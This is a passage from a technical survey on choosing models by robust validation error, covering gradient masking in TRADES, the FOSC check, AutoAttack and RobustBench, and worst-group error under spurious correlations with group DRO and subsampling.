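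The theorem makes no assumption about how the candidates were trained, so it covers neural networks. The bound is looser than the factor of two suggests, because the excess includes error that no classifier could avoid. If the best candidate is 12 points above the ideal standard error, and 10 of those points are unavoidable, the first term is still 24 points. Another version of the theorem replaces the factor of two with a number as close to one as desired, but this makes the constant in the second term larger. Neither version gives a value for its constant, so the theorem cannot be used to calculate how many images to hold out.

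### What standard validation error misses

Choosing a model by standard error fails because standard error doesn't measure how many inputs lie near the decision boundary. Let 𝓔₀ be the model's excess standard error and *Bᵣ* its susceptibility, the probability that an attack can change its prediction. Zhang and colleagues show that excess robust error is always at least half of 𝓔₀ + *Bᵣ* and at most 𝓔₀ + *Bᵣ*. A standard validation score reflects only 𝓔₀, so it misses differences in *Bᵣ*.

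They compared the two ways of selecting in a simulation with 400 examples and a single input *x* between 0 and 1. The probability of a positive label was

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14(2x-1)\,|2x-1|$$

which is only 51% at *x* = 0.6, so labels near the middle are almost random. The candidates fitted curves to the labels over intervals of different widths, and wider intervals gave smoother classifiers. Selection by robust validation error led to lower robust error, and its advantage grew as the attack radius increased towards 0.08. It raised standard error only modestly, and only at the larger radii. Under standard selection, *Bᵣ* rose sharply with the attack radius.

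Suppose, for example, that a rough classifier wrongly predicts the negative class for inputs between 0.575 and 0.625. The labels there are nearly random, so the mistake adds only about 0.1 percentage points to standard error. But it also creates two new decision boundaries, so an attacker who can move inputs by 0.02 can change the prediction on another 8% of them, which raises robust error by about 4 percentage points.

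Putting standard accuracy first and robustness second can make robust error shrink more slowly as the number of examples *n* grows. Zhang and colleagues show this in an example with one input, α = 1/2, an attack radius of *n*^(−1/2) and a label probability that changes at most in proportion to the change in the input. The best achievable excess robust error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−3/8), but only in proportion to *n*^(−1/3) if the classifier must also achieve the best rate for standard error, which is *n*^(−1/2).

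The ratio between the two is *n*^(1/24). Ignoring constants, the excess is therefore 57% larger with 50,000 examples and 78% larger with a million. Both errors still tend to zero and the penalty grows very slowly, so this example alone is a weak reason not to select by standard error. The DyART sweep described earlier is a much stronger reason, because the model with the best standard accuracy had almost no AutoAttack accuracy.

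An application may still need a minimum standard accuracy. If so, it is sensible to discard the models that fall below it and choose the most robust of the rest. It is worth trying more than one minimum. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, lowering the minimum had no effect on robust error at first, then reduced it, and then stopped helping.

### Choosing the validation attack

The theorem assumes that the validation score is the true worst-case error. In practice, people measure error under a particular attack, which may miss input changes that cause errors, and it misses more of them on some models than on others.

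In one example where nothing looks wrong, Pang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with attacks that stop soon after they succeed. They allowed the attack one more step at each of two set epochs.

| Training attack | Standard accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Weakened, extra steps at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
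| Weakened, extra steps at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| Weakened, extra steps at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

The schedule with extra steps at epochs 40 and 100 lowers robust accuracy by 0.36 points under PGD-10 and by 2.47 points under AutoAttack. A validation set of 1,000 images is too small to reliably detect a 0.36-point difference. The two models would therefore appear equally robust to someone using PGD-10, who would reasonably choose the one with four points more standard accuracy, even though it is less robust.

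When two attacks favour different models, choosing either model often gives similar robust accuracy. When Pang and colleagues varied label smoothing on a Wide ResNet, PGD-10 accuracy was highest at 0.4 and AutoAttack accuracy at 0.2, but choosing 0.4 would have lowered AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.3 points. PGD-10 is adequate for comparing checkpoints or small variations of one recipe. It is least reliable when the candidates differ in their training attack or loss function, since those can change how easily PGD finds errors.

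### When gradient masking wins the comparison

Gradient masking is more dangerous because it raises the validation score, so a search that keeps the model with the highest PGD-10 accuracy will tend to pick a masked model if any are among the candidates.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found masking in TRADES, which many researchers use as a baseline. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. The table shows the accuracy of two of these networks under each attack. AutoAttack combines the attacks in the last four rows.

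| Attack | Normal run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD-10 | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |
| APGD-CE (PGD with automatic step sizes) | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| APGD-DLR (the same with a different loss) | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| FAB (looks for the smallest change that causes an error) | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack (random search, no gradients) | 24.3% | 12.2% |

The masked run has higher standard accuracy and PGD-10 accuracy than the other run, but it is about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack is a random search that ignores gradients, so it should be weaker than PGD. It succeeds far more often than PGD on the masked model, which shows that the problem is gradient masking.

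Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least 8 points above its accuracy under Square Attack. The frequency of masked runs on CIFAR-100 depended strongly on the settings. The penalty weight refers to the weight in the TRADES loss, and the learning rate was 0.1.

| Penalty weight | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
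| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

On CIFAR-10, with a batch size of 256, masking appeared in one of six runs at a penalty weight of 1 and in none at 3 or 6. Most of these experiments kept the learning rate constant. When the learning rate was cut twice, as is usual, masking on CIFAR-100 disappeared at a weight of 3 but remained in all three runs at a weight of 1. Those three runs averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack. The common TRADES recipe for CIFAR-10 is therefore fairly safe. The risk is greater when tuning the penalty weight on a dataset with many classes, since the search will include low values.

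The probable cause is the form of the TRADES loss. The training attack alters each image to move the network's output away from its output on the original, and the training step reduces that difference. A network can lower this loss by making its gradients uninformative around the training images, so that the attack fails to find a damaging change. In one masked run, accuracy on attacked training images briefly exceeded accuracy on unaltered ones, which should not happen if the attack is working.

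A cheap way to detect this uses the gradient *g* at the point where the attack stopped. If δ is the final change to the image, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is

$$\text{FOSC}=\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-\langle\delta,g\rangle$$

FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the allowed set. Suppose an image has three pixels, ε is 8, the perturbation δ is (8, −8, 2) and the loss gradient *g* is (0.04, −0.002, 0.09). Then ε‖*g*‖₁ is 8 × 0.132 = 1.056 and ⟨δ, *g*⟩ is 0.516, so FOSC is the difference, 0.54. All of it comes from the third pixel, which could still move 6 units in the direction that raises the loss. A high value means that the attack did not converge.

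In the masked run that Li and colleagues followed, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102 while PGD-10 accuracy barely changed. As a remedy, they accept a new best checkpoint only if its FOSC is below a threshold. When FOSC exceeds the threshold, they also add random noise to the images in the next ten batches, which usually pushes the network out of the masked state. With the same seeds, this raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, matching normal runs.

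FOSC cannot replace a gradient-free attack. If the gradient is exactly zero, FOSC is also zero, even if the attack has failed. A model that blocks PGD by completely flattening its loss would pass the FOSC check but could still fail under Square Attack.

### Screening first, then a strong attack

Running AutoAttack on every checkpoint takes too much computation, and relying on PGD-10 alone is risky. Using them in two stages avoids most of both problems:

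1. **Screen every checkpoint.** After each epoch, run PGD-10 on the same 1,000 held-out images and record robust error and FOSC. Create the altered images afresh for each checkpoint, because images altered to fool one model are only a transfer attack on another. From each run, keep several good checkpoints in case the top one is masked.
2. **Test the finalists.** Run Square Attack on the best few models and reject any on which it beats PGD-10 clearly. Then run AutoAttack on the rest, with more held-out images if possible, and choose the model with the lowest error. If two models differ by less than the standard error of the paired difference, standard accuracy is a reasonable tie-breaker.

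Brooks and colleagues followed part of this scheme in their comparison of margin-based methods. They used 20-step PGD on 1,024 validation images for early stopping, an improved PGD attack to choose settings, and AutoAttack only for the final evaluation. The model described earlier looked robust under the improved PGD but not under AutoAttack, whereas the chosen DyART model scored only 0.28 points lower under AutoAttack. If they had run AutoAttack on several finalists before choosing, the broken model would not have reached the final comparison.

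Some screening methods need no attack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a testing framework that begins with a score based on how well a network's internal features separate the classes. Computing the score takes about a thirtieth as long as running PGD. Talluri reports that the score's rankings agree with AutoAttack's at a Kendall's τ of at least 0.81. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.81 means that about one pair in ten is reversed, which is good enough for discarding weak candidates but not for choosing the best model. The score has been validated only on convolutional networks, so it may not work for other architectures.

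A single average can also hide poor robustness in one group of images, so groups that matter need scores of their own.

### Can norms, margins or flatness replace validation?

If we could select a model using a measure calculated only from the training images and the parameters, we could train on the held-out images too. Explanations of robust overfitting suggest several candidates, such as small weights, large margins and a flat loss surface.

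Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), tested about two dozen measures. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, training method, batch size and five other options. They then compared each measure with the robust generalisation gap under PGD-10 and with robust test accuracy, which matters more for selection. The table gives Kendall's τ for some of the measures.

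| Measure, calculated on training images | τ with robust gap | τ with robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Path norm (combines weights along all routes through the network) | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Product of the layers' weight norms | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Average margin under attack | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Sharpness, worst change to the parameters | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Average sharpness | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Size of the loss gradient with respect to the input | −0.42 | −0.17 |

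Networks with larger margins had larger generalisation gaps, contrary to the idea that large margins protect a model. This is probably because a network with large margins on attacked training images has fitted those images very closely. The networks that were most robust on test images had an average training loss under attack between 0.5 and 1.0, so a much lower loss suggests overfitting.

The gap is a poor target for selection because a network that fails on every attacked image in both sets has a gap of zero. This may also explain why two studies of flatness appear to disagree. Stutz and colleagues found that flatter networks had lower robust test loss, while Kim and colleagues found that flatness measures predicted the gap poorly or in the wrong direction. But average sharpness, the measure Stutz and colleagues proposed, had a τ of −0.42 with robust test accuracy, so flatter networks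 tended to be more robust.

Kim and colleagues found that the size of the input gradient predicted the gap most consistently, even among networks with similar training losses. It also predicted the gap for more than 100 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. Yet its τ with robust test accuracy was only −0.17. Weight norms predicted the gap better among networks of the same architecture, but still weakly, with τ for the product of norms rising from 0.18 to 0.37.

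The best measures reached a τ of about 0.6 with robust test accuracy, so they ordered about 80% of network pairs correctly. Many of those pairs were easy to order because the networks ranged from completely fragile to highly robust. A validation set of 1,000 images would correctly order about 98% of pairs whose robust accuracy differs by two points and that disagree on 10% of images. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024), a later paper that proposes another predictor, still describes finding a reliable one as challenging.

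Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, describe a further weakness of measures based on trained parameters, which they call fragility. A small change in training can greatly change the measure while barely affecting test error. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing with training sets of increasing size. With SGD, the path norm began near 100,000 and fell steadily as data was added. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and fluctuated. Lowering Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it above 100,000. Test error was similar in all three cases.

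This is partly because many networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel changes in the scale of the weights. Zhang and Louis prove that two training schedules can produce the same predictions at every step while the weights in one grow far larger. A measure that depends on the size of the weights would rank these models differently even though their predictions are identical.

Zhang and Louis's experiments concern standard error, so they don't show how much the same changes would affect predictions of robust error. Some researchers argue that a measure should respond to the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which function the network learns. Zhang and Louis agree when the network's predictions change, and object only when the measure changes but those predictions don't. The alternative they favour estimates how likely random weights are to fit the training data. It tracks the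 difficulty of a dataset well, but it has the same value for every optimiser and learning rate, so it can't be used to choose between them.

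## Worst-case error across groups of data

A model can also do badly on part of its data even when nobody attacks it. Suppose most water birds in a training set appear against water and most land birds against land. A classifier can then score well by relying on the background, but it will mislabel many water birds photographed on land. A pattern like this, which predicts the label for most examples but has nothing to do with what the label means, is called a spurious correlation.

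### Worst-group error and group DRO

To measure the problem, researchers divide the data into groups, usually one for each combination of label and spurious attribute, such as "water bird on land". Worst-group error is the error on the group where the model does worst:

$$\text{worst-group error}=\max_{g}\;P\big[f(x)\neq y \mid \text{group } g\big]$$

Take 1,000 test photographs, 950 of birds against their usual background and 50 of birds against the other one, and compare two models:

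| Model | Error, usual background | Error, unusual background | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 40% |
| B | 6% | 10% | 6.2% | 10% |

Selection by average error would choose model A, although it fails four times as often on the rare group.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains for the worst group directly. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all *n* examples, whereas group DRO minimises the largest of the group averages:

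$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) gave a practical algorithm for this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The program keeps a weight for each group. When it draws an example with loss ℓ from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then scales the parameter update by the group's weight. For example, if two groups each have weight 0.5 and η = 0.1, an example from the first group with a loss of 2 raises that group's weight to 0.55. This adds less than 5% to training time.

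### When the training loss vanishes

If the loss in that example were 0.001 instead of 2, the weight would stay at 0.5. Group DRO is difficult to use on large networks for this reason. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss on any group, so the worst-group objective has nothing left to correct. Any remaining errors on the rare group are due to poor generalisation.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three datasets:

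- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show water birds on land.
- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. The smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions. The smallest group is 1,521 pairs where the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

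They started from pre-trained networks, a ResNet-50 for images and the language model BERT for text. The strong L2 penalty was 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, compared with a standard value of 0.0001. Early stopping on the image datasets meant training for a single epoch. All figures are test errors.

| Dataset | Settings | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
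|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 2.7% | 40.0% | 2.6% | 23.1% |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 | 4.3% | 78.7% | 3.4% | 15.4% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.2% | 93.3% | 6.8% | 14.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 5.2% | 58.9% | 5.3% | 58.9% |
| CelebA | Strong L2 | 4.2% | 62.2% | 6.5% | 13.3% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 5.4% | 75.0% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 17.5% | 34.3% | 18.0% | 33.6% |
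| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 17.2% | 34.0% | 18.6% | 22.3% |

At standard settings, every model classified at least 99% of its worst training group correctly, and group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. The argument does not explain the result on Waterbirds, where group DRO lowered worst-group error by 17 points even though it fitted all the training data. Many different networks fit the same data, and the group weights early in training may have led to a better one.

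Adding regularisation to ordinary training made it worse on both image datasets. A strongly penalised network cannot fit everything, and ordinary training fits the rare group poorly because that group contributes little to the average loss. On Waterbirds, error on the worst training group rose to 64% with ordinary training but only to 2.5% with group DRO. Regularisation therefore has to be combined with an objective that protects the rare group. The type of regularisation also matters, since stronger L2 penalties did not help BERT on MultiNLI. In adversarial training, by contrast, early stopping alone lowers robust error because the objective already targets the worst case.

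Even the penalised Waterbirds model had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy on its smallest group, compared with 1.0 on its largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n*_g to each group's training loss, where *n*_g is the group's size and *C* is a constant to tune. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group (56 images) and 0.03 for the largest (3,498 images), so training gives the smallest group more weight. Worst-group error fell from 15.4% to 9.5%, while average error rose from 3.4% to 6.3%. On CelebA, the adjustment reduced worst-group error by only 1.1 points.

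With the penalty and stopping point tuned for both methods, group DRO lowered worst-group error by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. Average error rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

### Larger models and rare groups

A simpler way to protect rare groups is reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size this way. Average error fell as the models grew, but worst-group error rose. On CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and exceeded 60% for networks wide enough to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for a model with 90 random features and 42.4% for the best model that fitted all the training data.

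Their explanation is that a large model tends towards the solution that memorises the fewest examples. In one of their simulations, 90% of the 3,000 training examples were in groups where the spurious attribute matched the label. Each input had 100 spurious features with little noise and 100 genuine ones with a hundred times the noise variance. A classifier that averages the genuine features is wrong about 16% of the time, so it would have to memorise roughly 480 examples, whereas one that uses the spurious features has to memorise only the 300 minority examples. Large models did rely on the spurious features, and their worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model.

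If the groups are equal in size, the spurious solution requires memorising 1,500 examples and loses its advantage. In the simulation, large models then had lower worst-group error than any small one. This result suggests discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups match the smallest. On CelebA, this subsampling keeps 3.4% of the images. A large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%, ten points lower than the small reweighted network, with about the same average error. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a similar benefit for a linear classifier when extreme feature values are fairly common.

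Reweighting fails in large models for a reason that holds exactly for linear classifiers. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, training without a penalty converges to the largest-margin classifier, whatever positive weights the examples have. Subsampling removes examples, so it can change that classifier. Sagawa and colleagues also proved that, with enough noise features to memorise, the largest-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. Their theorem requires the majority to make up at least 99.95% of the data, so it shows that the harm can occur but gives little evidence of how common it is.

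The warning about size does not hold in every experiment. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that larger models did no worse on the worst group under ordinary training without group labels. Larger pre-trained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made little difference for randomly initialised networks.

More recent evidence comes from vision-language models, which classify images by matching them to text descriptions. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 of them without further training. The rank correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on the worst group in CelebA and 0.05 on the worst group in UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead the model. Increasing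 only model size raised worst-group error on UrbanCars by 4.2 points on average, but it lowered the error in 12 comparisons and raised it in 13, so the average poorly predicts the effect on any one model. Training-set size correlated more strongly with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, at 0.41.

### Choosing models by their worst group

Three of those vision-language models had ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85%, but their worst-group errors on UrbanCars were 14%, 26% and 69%. Average accuracy is therefore a weak basis for model selection when worst-group error matters, just as standard accuracy is when models face adversarial attacks.

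Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured how much worst-group error rises when models are selected by average error. They tried 50 combinations of settings per method on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments. The table shows worst-group test error averaged over the four datasets. For the last column, they selected by worst-group error but fixed weight decay at 0.0001 and did not use early stopping.

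| Method | Selected by worst-group validation error | Selected by average validation error | Weak regularisation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.5% | 42.1% | 35.9% |
| Reweighting groups | 21.6% | 38.8% | 33.6% |
| Subsampling groups | 21.2% | 31.6% | 22.7% |
| Group DRO | 19.5% | 34.4% | 29.8% |

Group labels help more in the validation set than in the training set. Using them only for model selection lowers the worst-group error of ordinary training by 15.6 points, and also using them for training, through group DRO, lowers it by another 7 points. Group DRO with models selected by average error does worse than ordinary training with models selected by worst-group error. The last column supports the earlier finding that group DRO needs regularisation, and shows that subsampling hardly needs it.

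With the wider search, ordinary training had a worst-group error of 14.5% on Waterbirds and 20.3% on CelebA, compared with 36.3% and 52.2% in the 2019 experiments. Group DRO's lead fell from 28 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7.2 on CelebA, but stayed at about 10 on MultiNLI. Much of the original lead on the two image datasets was probably due to a poorly tuned baseline.

A related problem is doing well on a kind of data missing from training, such as sketches after training on photographs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares nine methods on seven datasets of this kind, using 45,900 trained networks. It reports average accuracy on the unseen data, so its results do not directly measure worst-group error. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any selection rule, and group DRO was slightly worse. The accuracy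 of ordinary training ranged from 63.8% to 68.9% depending on the selection rule. The highest figure came from selecting on data like the test data, which would not be available in practice. The paper concludes that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

Choosing a model by its worst-group error requires enough validation examples from that group. A random validation set of 1,000 images with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set would include about 12 water birds on land. If the true error on them were 15%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, too large to compare most models. The benchmark avoids this problem by balancing the backgrounds in its validation set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) kept the training set's imbalance in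 its validation data and found that model selection and tuning became unreliable.

The same balancing helps explain an apparent counterexample. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a worst-group error of 10.7% on Waterbirds with no group labels in training or selection, against 9.1% with them. The paper attributes this result to validation data that are representative of the test data. Rare groups already count heavily in the average on a balanced validation set, so the result may not hold for a validation set split at random from skewed data.

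Many recent methods, including *ProME* (2026), need group labels for validation but not for training. When no group labels exist, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) selects models by their accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels. This criterion can miss a failure confined to a small part of a class.

### What the trainer must know in advance

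With both adversarial attacks and groups of data, a model can fit the training data closely and still fail on new data, and its average error can be low while its worst-case error is high. But robust error takes the maximum over changes to each input and then averages over inputs, whereas worst-group error averages within each group and then takes the maximum over groups.

Measuring worst-group error takes no attack, so gradient masking cannot distort it. Its main uncertainty comes from small groups.

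Measuring worst-case error across groups also requires different knowledge from measuring it across adversarial perturbations. A threat model such as "at most 8/255 per pixel" applies to any image without further labelling. For groups, someone has to suspect a particular spurious attribute, such as the image background, and label it, at least in the validation set. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell from the scores that the model depends on that attribute.

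Group DRO can reduce worst-group error even when the group labels are inexact. In one of their 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO's error on the worst of the four original groups was 21.1%, compared with 13.3% when it used the gender label and 62.2% for ordinary training.

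Robustness to attacks gives some protection against changes in the data. In the linear setting of Donhauser and colleagues, a model that withstands changes of up to a given size also withstands a shift of the same size in the average input. But replacing a lake with a forest changes pixels by far more than the 8/255 used in the usual adversarial training, so that training offers no such guarantee for Waterbirds.

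Hierarchical DRO, which Jo and colleagues proposed in 2026, minimises the loss on the worst group after an attacker has moved each example's internal representation in the network by up to a radius ε_g. Their rule makes ε_g proportional to 1/√*n*_g, where *n*_g is the group's size, so the smallest Waterbirds group would get a radius about eight times that of the largest. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, point out that the right radius is generally unknown and may differ between groups. They learn the radii during training by minimising worst-group loss on validation data, which removes the search over radii but still requires group labels for that data.

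## Judging a claimed gain in robustness

Papers on robust training usually claim that a new method gives a robust error a few points lower than an older one. A different stopping point or weight decay can change robust error by just as much. If the two models also differ in such settings, the comparison can't show whether the method or the settings caused the gain.

### TRADES and plain adversarial training

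The 2019 paper on TRADES reported 43.4% robust error on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues' network, which used plain PGD training, had 54.2% error under a 20-step attack. According to Rice and colleagues, researchers typically saw the TRADES result as a substantial improvement in training method.

However, the TRADES model came from an early checkpoint and the older one from the end of training. Rice and colleagues ran both methods to the end and recorded the best checkpoint of each. The apparent advantage of TRADES depends on which checkpoints we compare:

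| Checkpoints compared | Robust error, TRADES | Robust error, plain PGD training | Advantage of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES stopped early, plain training at the end | 43.4% | 51.4% | 8.0 points |
| Both at the end | 50.6% | 51.4% | 0.8 points |
| Both stopped early | 43.4% | 42.3% | −1.1 points |

The 51.4% comes from a ten-step attack, so the first two differences are approximate. The third depends on the version of PGD used. With Rice and colleagues' own, slightly stronger version, the early-stopped errors rose to 45.0% for TRADES and 43.2% for plain training, a difference of 1.8 points instead of 1.1. They concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of almost all recent improvements on plain PGD training.

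Pang and colleagues replied that this comparison was confounded too. The TRADES code already stopped training early, one epoch after cutting the learning rate at epoch 75. Rice and colleagues' plain training also did much better than Mądry and colleagues' version even without early stopping, so something else must have changed. Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005, while TRADES used 0.0002. The two setups also differed in how they initialised the PGD attack and in the batch-normalisation mode during attacks.

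Pang and colleagues then trained the same Wide ResNet with each method, using several combinations of settings. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Weight decay | Batch normalisation during attacks | Plain PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | Training mode | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0002 | Evaluation mode | not reported | 51.5% |
| 0.0005 | Training mode | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| 0.0005 | Evaluation mode | 51.9% | 53.8% |

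When each method keeps its original settings, plain training has higher robust accuracy than TRADES (52.2% against 51.5%). With matched settings, TRADES is 1.6 to 2.2 points higher. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because repeated TRADES runs in the same work varied by only a few tenths of a point. TRADES therefore seems to improve robustness by about two points, rather than the eleven that the original figures suggested. It also lowered standard accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points in the matched comparisons.

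Settings varied just as much across other papers. Of the 21 published set-ups that Pang and colleagues collected, only those of TRADES and of Rice and colleagues used early stopping. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, and batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256. A difference between the headline figures of two such papers can therefore reflect their settings as well as their methods.

### Standard attacks and a public leaderboard

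Until 2020, most researchers tested their defences with attacks they had chosen and tuned themselves. Croce and Hein then introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. They ran AutoAttack on published defences, and in all but one case they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. It was more than 10 percentage points lower in 13 of 49 cases and more than 30 points lower in 8.

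*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) presents a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The leaderboard's tutorial shows that a model's score depends on the attack. On the same 50 test images, one model scores 58% under plain PGD, 54% after the first of AutoAttack's attacks and 52% after the second.

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of unusual defences, so RobustBench restricts what it accepts:

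- The model's gradients with respect to the input must generally not be zero.
- The model must give the same output every time for the same input, with no randomness.
- Computing the output must not involve solving an optimisation problem.

Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The leaderboard makes an exception for defences with a proven guarantee.

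Even an accepted model may need an adaptive attack, one designed around its particular defence. The standard advice comes from a 2019 checklist by Carlini and others, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises as using adaptive attacks, using several kinds of attack and checking that they have converged. RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks because it aims to list the best known estimate of each model's robustness.

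The case of *MeanSparse* (2024) shows how much this can matter. The method suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. The paper also tests it against an adaptive version of PGD that penalises changes to those features. Accuracy was lower under this attack than under ordinary PGD, but the method still gave a clear gain. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the largest MeanSparse model at 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would put it 1.6 points above the best unmodified network of the same architecture. RobustBench's own table lists it at 73.10%, 0.6 points below that network. The other three leaderboards that Bunzel covers show similar reversals. A stronger attack may have lowered the scores, but neither source explains the difference.

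A higher place on the leaderboard doesn't mean a better training method. RobustBench lists Rice and colleagues' plain PGD training at 53.42% robust accuracy and TRADES at 53.08%, but the plain PGD model uses a network twice as wide. RobustBench also lists TRADES as a 34-layer network, whereas Rice and colleagues say they matched its architecture with a 28-layer one.

### Best and final checkpoints

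Rice and colleagues reported both the best and the final checkpoint for each method, and asked other researchers to use validation sets and examine their learning curves. Reporting both checkpoints shows whether a method reaches a higher peak or only prevents the later decline. For example, Dong and colleagues' memorisation penalty raised PGD-10 accuracy by 9.9 points at the final checkpoint but by 3.2 at the best one. Someone who already uses early stopping should expect the smaller gain.

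The best-checkpoint score is fair only if the researchers used validation images to choose the checkpoint. For the TRADES comparison, Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose their early-stopped checkpoints, and acknowledged that this leaks information. The bias is probably small when researchers are only choosing among checkpoints from one run, since the checkpoint Rice and colleagues chose using a validation set was nearly as good. The bias is larger if researchers also use test scores to choose training settings, and it distorts a comparison most when only the new method benefits.

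### The current records

These were the most robust models in RobustBench's downloadable collection as of May 2026. The collection omits a few models on the full leaderboard.

| Dataset and threat model | Architecture | Year | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
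| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L (a transformer) | 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The best listed result for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks rose from 65.9% in 2020 to 71.1% in 2023 and 73.7% in 2024. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so either the best results are improving more slowly or fewer researchers are submitting models.

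Papers still report larger gains on smaller networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a 4.99-point gain in accuracy under an ensemble of attacks for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a modest loss of standard accuracy. The paper lists this ensemble separately from AutoAttack, so the gain can't be compared directly with RobustBench scores.

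### Attacked images that people also misread

A robust accuracy of 73.71% means that the top CIFAR-10 model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. But some attacked images no longer look like their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues asked GPT-4 and three members of their team to classify all 2,629 attacked images and state their confidence. The three team members then classified the unaltered versions.

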